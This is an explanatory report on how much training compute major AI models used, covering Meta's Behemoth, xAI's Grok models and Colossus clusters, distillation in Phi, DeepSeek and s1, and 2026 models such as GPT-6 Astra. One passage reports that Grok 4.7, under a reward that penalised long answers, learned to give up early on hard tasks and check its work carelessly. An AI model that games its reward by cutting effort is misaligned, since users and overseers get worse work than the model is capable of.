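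Meta postponed Behemoth's release within weeks and eventually abandoned the model. According to press reports, engineers had struggled to improve it enough to justify a release. Meta's announcement had described trouble with post-training. Its researchers threw out 95% of their fine-tuning examples for Behemoth, compared with about half for the smaller models, and had to rebuild their reinforcement learning system to handle a model of that size. They said the rebuilt system made training about ten times more efficient than in previous generations, but that figure refers to how well the system used its chips, not to capability gained per FLOP.

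Behemoth's compute was not entirely wasted, because Meta distilled Maverick from it while both models were in pre-training and reported substantial quality gains as a result. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters, so its own pre-training took only 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventeenth of Llama 3.1 405B's. Including Behemoth's training would make that figure 24 times larger. Neither Maverick's own training compute nor that of the unreleased Behemoth is therefore enough on its own to describe the compute used to develop Maverick.

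Meta's next models were more competitive. In July 2026, its Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted Meta among six companies with a model above 50, though OpenAI's best model scored 59. By October, another Meta model, Muse Wonder Full, led one of the index's nine tests. These scores don't show how much of Meta's recovery from Llama 4 came from more efficient training and how much from more compute.

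### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI's training runs were several times larger than Behemoth's. The company pre-trained Grok 3, which it released in February 2025, on 100,000 H100s at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Three months at 40% utilisation would give 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July. At the launch, xAI showed a chart in which both models had the same amount of pre-training, and they also had the same price, so they may share a base model.

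The main difference was reinforcement learning. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The launch chart put the stage roughly level with pre-training, but it did not make clear whether xAI was comparing FLOP or chip time. The distinction matters because chips reach a lower utilisation when a model is generating its own attempts. Epoch AI assumes 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training in a study of other developers. There are two ways to read the chart:

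- If xAI meant equal FLOP, reinforcement learning was half of a total of about 6 × 10^26.
- If it meant equal chip time, and the chips did about 30% as many operations per hour during reinforcement learning, the stage added only about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a little under a quarter of a total of 4 × 10^26.

Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is between the two. It doesn't fit easily with Epoch AI's other estimate, that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips would have done 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so reaching 5 × 10^26 would have required 57% utilisation, which is above the usual range even for pre-training. Some of the training may have used the faster 8-bit format. Epoch AI based both figures on statements by xAI, which it warns are often vague. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "a few times 10^26 FLOP".

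On either reading, reinforcement learning made up a large part of Grok 4's training compute, which was probably not true of o1 or o3. xAI's tenfold increase may have taken as long as pre-training, and another tenfold increase would have required several times as much compute as all of Grok 4's training.

Grok 4 ranked first with Artificial Analysis, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. It was also the best publicly available model on both versions of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The organisation behind ARC-AGI confirmed the result on problems that xAI had not seen, so leaked questions can't explain it. Grok 4 held the lead for about four weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.

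A forecaster who ranked models by compute would have been right about Grok 4's position that July but would have overestimated its lead, since most of its rivals had probably used far less. The same method would have badly misjudged GPT-5, which probably took a tenth of Grok 4's compute. Grok 4's compute is best seen as having helped xAI, founded only in 2023, catch up with much more experienced companies, though it did not keep xAI ahead of them for long.

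The margin may have been small because xAI's hardware was poorly suited to reinforcement learning. Grok 4's base model had about 3 trillion parameters, too many to fit in the memory of an ordinary eight-chip server, so it generated text slowly on that hardware. Generating text is most of the work in reinforcement learning. If so, xAI paid for far more chip time than it turned into useful training. This explanation is plausible, but xAI has not published enough to test it.

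### After Grok 4

xAI later became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and its rank has gone up and down since. These are its results on the Artificial Analysis index:

| Date | xAI's model | Score | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | – | first |
| 8 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 54 | fourth |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 61 | level with GPT-5.6 Sol, behind two Claude models |
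| 27 October 2026 | – | – | no xAI model in the top six |

Artificial Analysis occasionally revises the index, so scores from different dates aren't strictly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 59 in July and 61 in August.

Grok 4.5 scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3, the model it replaced. According to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026), its main strengths were coding and multi-step office work. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported that xAI had trained it with Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool. The timing suggests that Cursor's help mattered, although xAI also had more chips by then. Grok 4.6 added another 5 points just over a month later. That is too little time to plan and complete a much larger pre-training run, so the gain probably came mostly from post-training.

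Grok 4.6 also weakens the view that xAI gets little from its compute. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) found that on long office tasks it needed about 53 steps, compared with 103 for Claude Opus 5, and about a quarter of the input text. Claude Opus 5 scored higher on those tasks, but an index that ranks models at their highest effort doesn't show that Grok 4.6 did nearly as well with much less inference-time compute. The effort setting can affect a score more than the choice of developer does. In the October index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, even though its training was the same.

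Grok 4.7 had a problem unrelated to the amount of compute. In September, Musk said its release would slip by a few days, possibly because the reinforcement learning reward had penalised long answers too heavily. The model had learned to give up early on hard tasks and check its work carelessly, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), a Chinese news report. Such a penalty uses no extra compute, but it can cancel out much of the improvement that training compute was meant to produce.

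By 27 October, xAI had again fallen behind. Artificial Analysis (2026) put five models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of its rebuilt index, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with a score of 50. In November, Musk told a user that the next model, Grok 4.8, could not beat Claude Opus 5.5. He expected Grok 5 to do so, perhaps in two or three months.

Grok 5 was supposed to show what xAI's newer and larger site, Colossus 2, could do. In November 2025, Musk said that it would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4, and would be the smartest AI in the world by every measure. xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026, but it had still not appeared in early December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Part of the delay may be because xAI spent six to eight months rewriting its software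 for training and running models.

### Cluster size as an early signal

Colossus is the best test of whether the size of a cluster, a group of connected chips that can train one model, predicts the next model's training compute, because xAI has been unusually open about its sites and has done most of its work at just two. The first 100,000 chips were running in the second half of 2024, several months before Grok 3 came out. An outsider who assumed a three-month run at normal utilisation would have estimated Grok 3's compute about as well as anyone can today.

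The same method failed for Grok 5. The two Colossus sites together had computing power equal to about 550,000 H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they could have done 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, more than three times the estimate for Grok 4. Grok 5's planned release date made a run of that size look likely.

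| What outsiders could see | Possible run in 90 days | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 H100s at Colossus, 2024 | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Grok 3 at about that scale, then Grok 4, which ranked first for about a month |
| 550,000 H100-equivalents at both sites, end of 2025 | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP | no Grok 5 by early December 2026 |

xAI found another use for much of this capacity. By May 2026, it had agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, equal to about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX's filings with the US financial regulator put the number of chips involved at about 325,000, according to 新智元. The buildings and chips were as visible as before, but many of them were now working for one of xAI's strongest competitors.

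xAI also divided what it kept. In April 2026, Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. xAI wants to expand the site to the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, which could do 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Split evenly among seven models, that would be 6 × 10^26 each, hardly more than Grok 4 used. The largest models would surely get more than an equal share, but an outsider can't tell how much more.

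A single impressive site can also make a company seem to have more computing power than it does. xAI had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s in total at the end of 2025, while OpenAI had about 1.7 million spread over many sites. The total is also a better guide than the largest site to how many experiments each company could run. But a total can include computing power used for other purposes. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, but outside estimates from mid-2025 assigned roughly half of Meta's computing power to choosing posts and advertisements for its social networks. It had trained Behemoth on just 32,000 chips.

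Epoch AI estimates that companies worldwide had bought the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Anyone who counts chips when they are sold will therefore expect the next training run too early.

A forecaster who watches clusters can miss a large run as well as predict one that doesn't happen. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on chips it rented from Amazon, so no new building in Abu Dhabi could have revealed the project. Rented chips now matter much more. Anthropic had two models ahead of Grok 4.6 in August 2026 and the top model in October, after it had begun renting chips from xAI. Nobody outside the companies knows how much Colossus contributed to those models, but a forecaster who credited its chips to their owner would have counted some of Anthropic's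 compute as xAI's.

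## Phi, DeepSeek and distilled models: strong results from small reported budgets

In 2023, Microsoft trained a programming model called phi-1 in about four days on eight chips. On a standard coding test, it beat a Google model that had used about 6,000 times as much training compute. Other developers have since reported similar results, including the Chinese company DeepSeek and a group of mostly academic researchers who trained a strong reasoning model in 26 minutes. Some of these developers saved compute by using better data or a more efficient design. Others didn't count the compute that another company had already used to train the model that generated their training text or the base model they started from.

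### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", which is usually larger. The original method has four steps:

1. The teacher reads a passage and, at each position, gives every possible next token a probability.
2. The student does the same with the same passage.
3. The training program measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.
4. It adjusts the student's parameters to bring them closer, and moves on to the next passage.

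The quantity that the program reduces is usually

loss = −Σ p × ln(q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Ordinary pre-training uses the same formula, with p equal to 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all the others. The teacher's probabilities contain more information. After "the soup was too", a real text shows only one continuation, perhaps "hot". A teacher might give 50% to "hot" and 30% to "salty", and the student learns about both from one example. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

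Developers can also have the teacher write text, known as synthetic data, and train the student on it as if a person had written it. They don't need the teacher's probabilities for this, so they can use a competitor's model that is available only through a paid service. The student can outperform the teacher, because developers can throw out bad outputs. For example, if a program runs the code the teacher writes and keeps only what passes the tests, the student learns from better answers than the teacher usually gives.

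Published compute figures for distilled models usually cover only the student's training. They leave out the compute used to train and run the teacher, which more than quadrupled the total for Google's Gemma 3 12B.

### Microsoft's Phi models

Microsoft based the Phi models on the idea that most text on the web is poor training material. For phi-1, its researchers had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code samples for educational value (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Textbooks Are All You Need*). They trained a simple classifier on the ratings and used it to select 6 billion of more than 35 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions.

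The model has 1.3 billion parameters and went through this small dataset about eight times, or 51 billion tokens in all. The 6ND rule gives 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP, which fits the reported 770 chip-hours at 46% utilisation. These are its results on two sets of short Python problems, beside those of two much larger models:

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (6ND) | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
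| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP | 50.6% | 55.5% |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| PaLM-Coder (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 35.9% | 47.0% |

Phi-1's lead over StarCoder is 17 points on HumanEval but only 3 on MBPP. The exercises phi-1 trained on probably explain much of the difference. Like HumanEval, they ask the model to complete a function from its description, and training on them raised phi-1's HumanEval score from 29% to 50.6%. Still, a 3-point lead is impressive for a model trained with less than 1/200 of StarCoder's compute.

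Part of the saving in compute was real, because filtering the code reduced the amount of training needed. In a test with smaller models, one trained on about 200 billion tokens of unfiltered code scored 12.2% on HumanEval, while one trained on about 75 billion filtered tokens scored 17.7%. But generating the synthetic text with GPT-3.5 took compute beyond phi-1's own pre-training. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters. At that size, generating 1.2 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, as much as phi-1's pre-training.

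Microsoft then applied the recipe on a larger scale. For phi-1.5, it added about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on common sense and general knowledge, according to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023). It trained Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, on 3.3 trillion tokens, using 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model as seemingly on a par with GPT-3.5.

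Phi-4 followed in December 2024, with 14 billion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, explain that synthetic text made up 40% of the training tokens and rewritten web pages another 15%. The teacher was GPT-4o, and phi-4 beat it on some tests:

| Benchmark | What it tests | phi-4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
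| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 56.1 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 80.4 | 66.3 | 74.6 |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 84.8 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 63.0 | 89.3 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 3.0 | 20.9 | 39.4 |

The MATH score for Llama 3.1 405B is probably too low, since Meta reports 77 and the model lost points under the test's strict format rules. Even so, phi-4 matched or beat it on many reasoning tests with about 1/45 of the training compute.

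Phi-4's compute savings did not extend to factual knowledge. To test the effect of synthetic text, Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on such text. It beat the earlier phi-3-medium on most tests but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. Phi-4's SimpleQA score makes it look worse than it is, because Microsoft trained it to decline questions it could not answer and the scoring method penalises this. But phi-4 still retains fewer facts than larger models, which Abdin and colleagues attribute to its size.

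GPT-4o also helped train Phi-4 after pre-training. Phi-4 scored 47.3 on GPQA after its first round of fine-tuning, below GPT-4o, and overtook it only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. For many of these pairs, GPT-4o wrote some of the answers and judged which was better. The "Secret Sauce" regression doesn't account for such help, which is one reason it gives Microsoft an efficiency factor of about 60.

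### Phi on fresh questions

A model trained on textbook-style exercises might have seen questions very like those in the tests. To check this, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People found the new problems about as hard as the old ones, so a model that does clearly worse on them has probably learned something specific to GSM8K.

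| Model | GSM8K | New problems | Change with a different prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | −5.0 points |
| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −3.4 points |
| Phi-3-mini (4k version) | 78.8% | 74.8% | −0.7 points |
| Phi-3-medium (4k version) | 87.4% | 85.4% | −1.8 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | +1.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | +1.2 points |

Nearly every Phi model did worse on the new problems, so leaked or very similar questions probably inflated their scores. The drop was usually a few points, and for some Phi-3 models it almost disappeared when the researchers changed the prompt. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct also fell by 6 points, so the problem was not limited to synthetic data. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, still scored 50.4% on the new problems, close to Llama 2 70B, which has 26 times as many parameters. The efficiency was mostly real, but a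 ranking based on the old test would have wrongly put Phi-2 ahead of Llama 2 70B.

Phi-4 did better on fresh material. Abdin and colleagues tested it on the AMC 10 and AMC 12 school mathematics contests of November 2024, whose questions appeared after they had collected all the training data. Phi-4 averaged more than 89 points out of 150 and beat much larger models, except for reasoning models such as Alibaba's QwQ. QwQ scored 124.5 but generated four times as many tokens. Phi-4's result is good evidence that its mathematical ability didn't come from leaked questions, though the contests had only 78 different questions and tested only mathematics.

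### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a mixture of experts with 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute, yet it outperformed that model and every other open model of the time. It roughly matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it was weaker on English factual knowledge.

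The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million NVIDIA H800 chip-hours for training V3, which would cost $5.576 million to rent at $2 an hour. The pre-training hours match the 6ND estimate at 35% utilisation, so the compute figure is credible. The dollar figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also can't include the cost of training the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled into V3, because only 5,000 of the chip-hours went to post-training.

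DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's base model further with reinforcement learning, which added about a fifth to the compute already used. During this stage, the AIME 2024 score of an experimental version called R1-Zero rose from 10% to 71%. R1 itself scored 79.8%, compared with 74.4% for OpenAI's o1.

Most of DeepSeek's saving in the final run was real. It came from activating few parameters per token, which the efficiency factor of 2.3 from the "Secret Sauce" regression apparently doesn't reflect.

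### A reasoning model from 1,000 examples

Compute figures can also be tiny because a developer starts from a model that is already trained. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and most of those that a Qwen model could already solve, then chose 1,000 examples across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

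| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (the starting point) | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, after 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, made to reason for longer | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| The same size of model, distilled from R1 with 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

Muennighoff and colleagues made the model reason for longer by stopping it from ending its reasoning and inserting the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. Its AIME score rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, but the gain is uncertain because AIME has only 30 problems and the rise represents two more correct answers. The gains levelled off after about six repetitions.

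The fine-tuning used about 7 chip-hours, or at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Training the Qwen model, at 554 tokens per parameter, had taken about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pre-trained model, and the details support this. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of Gemini's 1,000 answers correct, so the model can hardly have improved by learning right answers, and more likely learned to work through a problem at length. Training on all 59,000 examples didn't improve it substantially further.

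The quality of the examples mattered, since 1,000 random ones worked much worse. The teacher seems to matter too. Muennighoff and colleagues later released a better version, s1.1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that they replaced Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's for this version.

The s1 experiment shows that adding reasoning to an existing model takes little compute once stronger reasoning models are available to copy from. It is therefore little evidence of how much compute a developer would need to build a reasoning model from nothing. A forecaster who knew only the base model's training compute could not have known whether its AIME score would be 27% or 57%.

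### Learning from a competitor's model

The s1 paper names the model that s1 learned from, but companies rarely disclose this. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that publish most of their models, did have to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that MiniMax spent $141 million on research and training compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion in 2024.

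They may have been able to compete on such small budgets partly because they learned from stronger models. Anthropic has said that MiniMax ran a distillation campaign against Claude and collected more than 13 million exchanges, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. The evidence about Z.ai is much weaker. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but the model could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web.

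Producing 13 million exchanges takes surprisingly little compute. Suppose each contained 2,000 tokens of output and Claude had 200 billion active parameters. Anthropic has published neither number, so this is only an illustration:

2 × (200 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^6) × 2,000 = 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP

That is 1% of a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Adding the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs would barely change the student's total, even if those outputs greatly improved the student. The outputs are valuable because of the research and the far larger amount of compute that went into training the teacher.

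### Should the teacher count?

Phi-4's compute total can change a lot depending on what is counted. Epoch AI estimates that generating the model's synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training it. It also estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What the total includes | Training compute | Multiple of phi-4's own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| phi-4's pre-training | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 |
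| plus running GPT-4o to write the synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.25 |
| plus training GPT-4o | 1.1–5.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 13–61 |

Including the compute used to generate GPT-4o's output would change phi-4's total by no more than the uncertainty in phi-4's own training compute. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that training took 21 days on 1,920 H100s. At the usual 30–50% utilisation, that would amount to 1.0 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 20–100% more than the 6ND rule gives. Phi-4 is also an extreme case, because most models train on a smaller share of synthetic text.

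Including GPT-4o's training compute raises the total far more but is harder to justify. OpenAI trained GPT-4o for its own customers and would have done so without phi-4. If ten developers trained models on GPT-4o's output and each included all of its training compute, together they would count the same compute ten times. But Microsoft could not have made phi-4 this way without a model like GPT-4o.

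A forecast of how soon others can catch up with an existing model should leave out the compute used to train the teacher, since the teacher already exists. Leaving it out is misleading in a forecast of the frontier, because a company that wants to build a model better than every existing one has no stronger teacher to learn from. Phi-4's low training compute therefore doesn't mean that a successor to GPT-4o will take little compute to train.

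Reward models score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and developers may generate millions of answers to train one. Epoch AI's totals leave out the compute used to generate these answers, as they do for synthetic data. These omissions also matter for laws that set compute thresholds.

### Should failed runs and experiments count?

The training that produces a released model is a small part of what its developer spends. Press reports said OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, with the research figure being one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that cost was spread over two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first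 quarter of 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and an early version of o3.

Those final runs came to about 10% of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, trial runs, generating synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The estimate is rough: for GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price give a cost anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even at the top of that range, GPT-4.5 would account for less than a quarter of the spending.

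Denain and Wu found a similar pattern elsewhere:

| Company | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending. Chips tend to do fewer operations per hour during experiments, because jobs fail and machines sit idle, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

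A company that is catching up should be able to skip many experiments, because it can see what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. Three companies are too few to show whether the idea is right.

If final training runs also made up 10–23% of DeepSeek's compute spending, and V3 was its only final run in the period, DeepSeek would have spent $25–58 million on research and training compute, including the $5.6 million for V3's final run.

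A compute figure used to predict a particular model's capability should leave out failed runs and experiments, since they add nothing to that model's parameters. An estimate of what a company can achieve over several years should include them, because they are how the company finds better methods. A rival that learns those methods from a published paper gets much of the benefit without having to run the experiments itself.

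Total spending is easier for outsiders to find than the cost of a final training run, but it is a poor substitute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In 2024, final runs accounted for about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending, which includes serving customers. If that share were 3% or 15% in 2026, the budget for final runs would be $1.5 billion or $7.5 billion.

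## The larger models of 2026: Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic greatly improved their base models, after a period in which OpenAI's gains had come mostly from post-training and longer reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, probably used more training compute than GPT-4.5 and scored much higher, so more compute again went with greater capability. But neither company published its models' training compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from compute. In November, OpenAI instead published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a rival indicator of capability.

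### A forecast that came true

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 had used less. In October 2026, the New York Times put GPT-6 Astra's training at nearly an octillion (10^27) operations. According to the newspaper's figures, as relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, GPT-1 took 18 quintillion operations in 2018 and GPT-6 Astra took about fifty million times as many, or about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

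The Times relied on Epoch AI's estimates, not on a disclosure by OpenAI. Without a parameter or token count from the company, Epoch AI could not simply apply the 6ND rule, and it doesn't infer compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models. It most likely worked from chips, training time or spending, and even its most confident estimates could be off by a factor of 3.

The figure is at least plausible. A run of that size would take about 290,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or a sixth of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $1.3 billion, close to the low end of the spending on final runs implied by OpenAI's 2026 budget.

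| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2–5.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 9 × 10^26 FLOP | 166 |

On these estimates, GPT-6 Astra used 1.6 to 7.5 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI's forecast was very likely right. However, Epoch AI also supplied the estimates, so they don't independently confirm the forecast. The forecast was also fairly safe, since companies were already building much larger data centres.

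From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's training compute grew about threefold a year, compared with about fivefold for the largest language models since 2020. A forecast based on the old hundredfold increase per generation would have been far too high. Transformer had calculated that GPT-5 would need about 10^27 FLOP on that pattern, so GPT-6 would have needed 10^29. OpenAI reached roughly 10^27 with GPT-6, one generation late.

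### What the extra compute bought

GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points higher than GPT-5 and used about 18 times as much compute. The gain took 13 months, a pace of about 15 points a year. The frontier had already been advancing by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, while the best models' compute grew slowly. The larger training run therefore didn't visibly speed up progress on the index. It may have been necessary to maintain the pace, if Ord was right that the reinforcement learning gains that took little compute were running out.

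GPT-6 Astra was a small improvement on OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives it 61 on a different index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1.

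Some of the improvement came as shorter answers instead of higher scores. On coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 2 points higher. Its price per token was 2.5 times as high, so the cost was about the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the new model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. An index that sets no limit on how long models reason largely misses this kind of progress.

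Training compute may have replaced some inference-time compute here, but OpenAI attributes the result to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to be brief. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-5.6 Sol's training compute compares, so we can't tell how much the extra compute helped by comparing the two models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

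Many outsiders also saw Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, as a return to larger models. Their main evidence was its price, about five times that of its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. But a company can charge a higher price simply because customers will pay it.

Training compute is even harder to infer from price. A model with five times the active parameters takes five times the compute if it trains on the same amount of text, and 25 times if the text also increases fivefold, as it would under the Chinchilla rule. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has since said that the company's 2026 models took less compute than outsiders assumed.

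Mythos arrived during a period of faster progress at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's scores on AECI, its internal capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI tools had probably contributed much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. The acceleration began about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so a single larger model is unlikely to explain all of it.

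It could still explain part of it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the points quite well, while METR's analysis was evidence against a jump alone. This is weak evidence, because METR was allowed to publish very little of the underlying data, and dprkay had to guess which unnamed models on the chart belonged to the Mythos family.

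A company that suddenly trains a model five times larger gets some of its future progress early, and must multiply the size again to repeat the jump. A steeper trend in capability suggests a cause that is still at work, so the faster progress may continue.

Reinforcement learning is another possible cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still updated) points out that OpenAI's progress on the public Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but its pace also roughly doubled in late 2025. If Anthropic was later to use large-scale reinforcement learning, each company had one speed-up of the same kind, and neither needed a much larger base model for it. The timing fits this explanation, although Anthropic's public scores are sparse and noisy.

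### OpenAI's loss curve

Pretraining loss separates the base model from everything done to it afterwards. The losses that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published in November come from a fixed set of the company's own code that OpenAI kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens |
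| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

The loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 then reached about the same loss as GPT-4.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, had a far lower loss than either.

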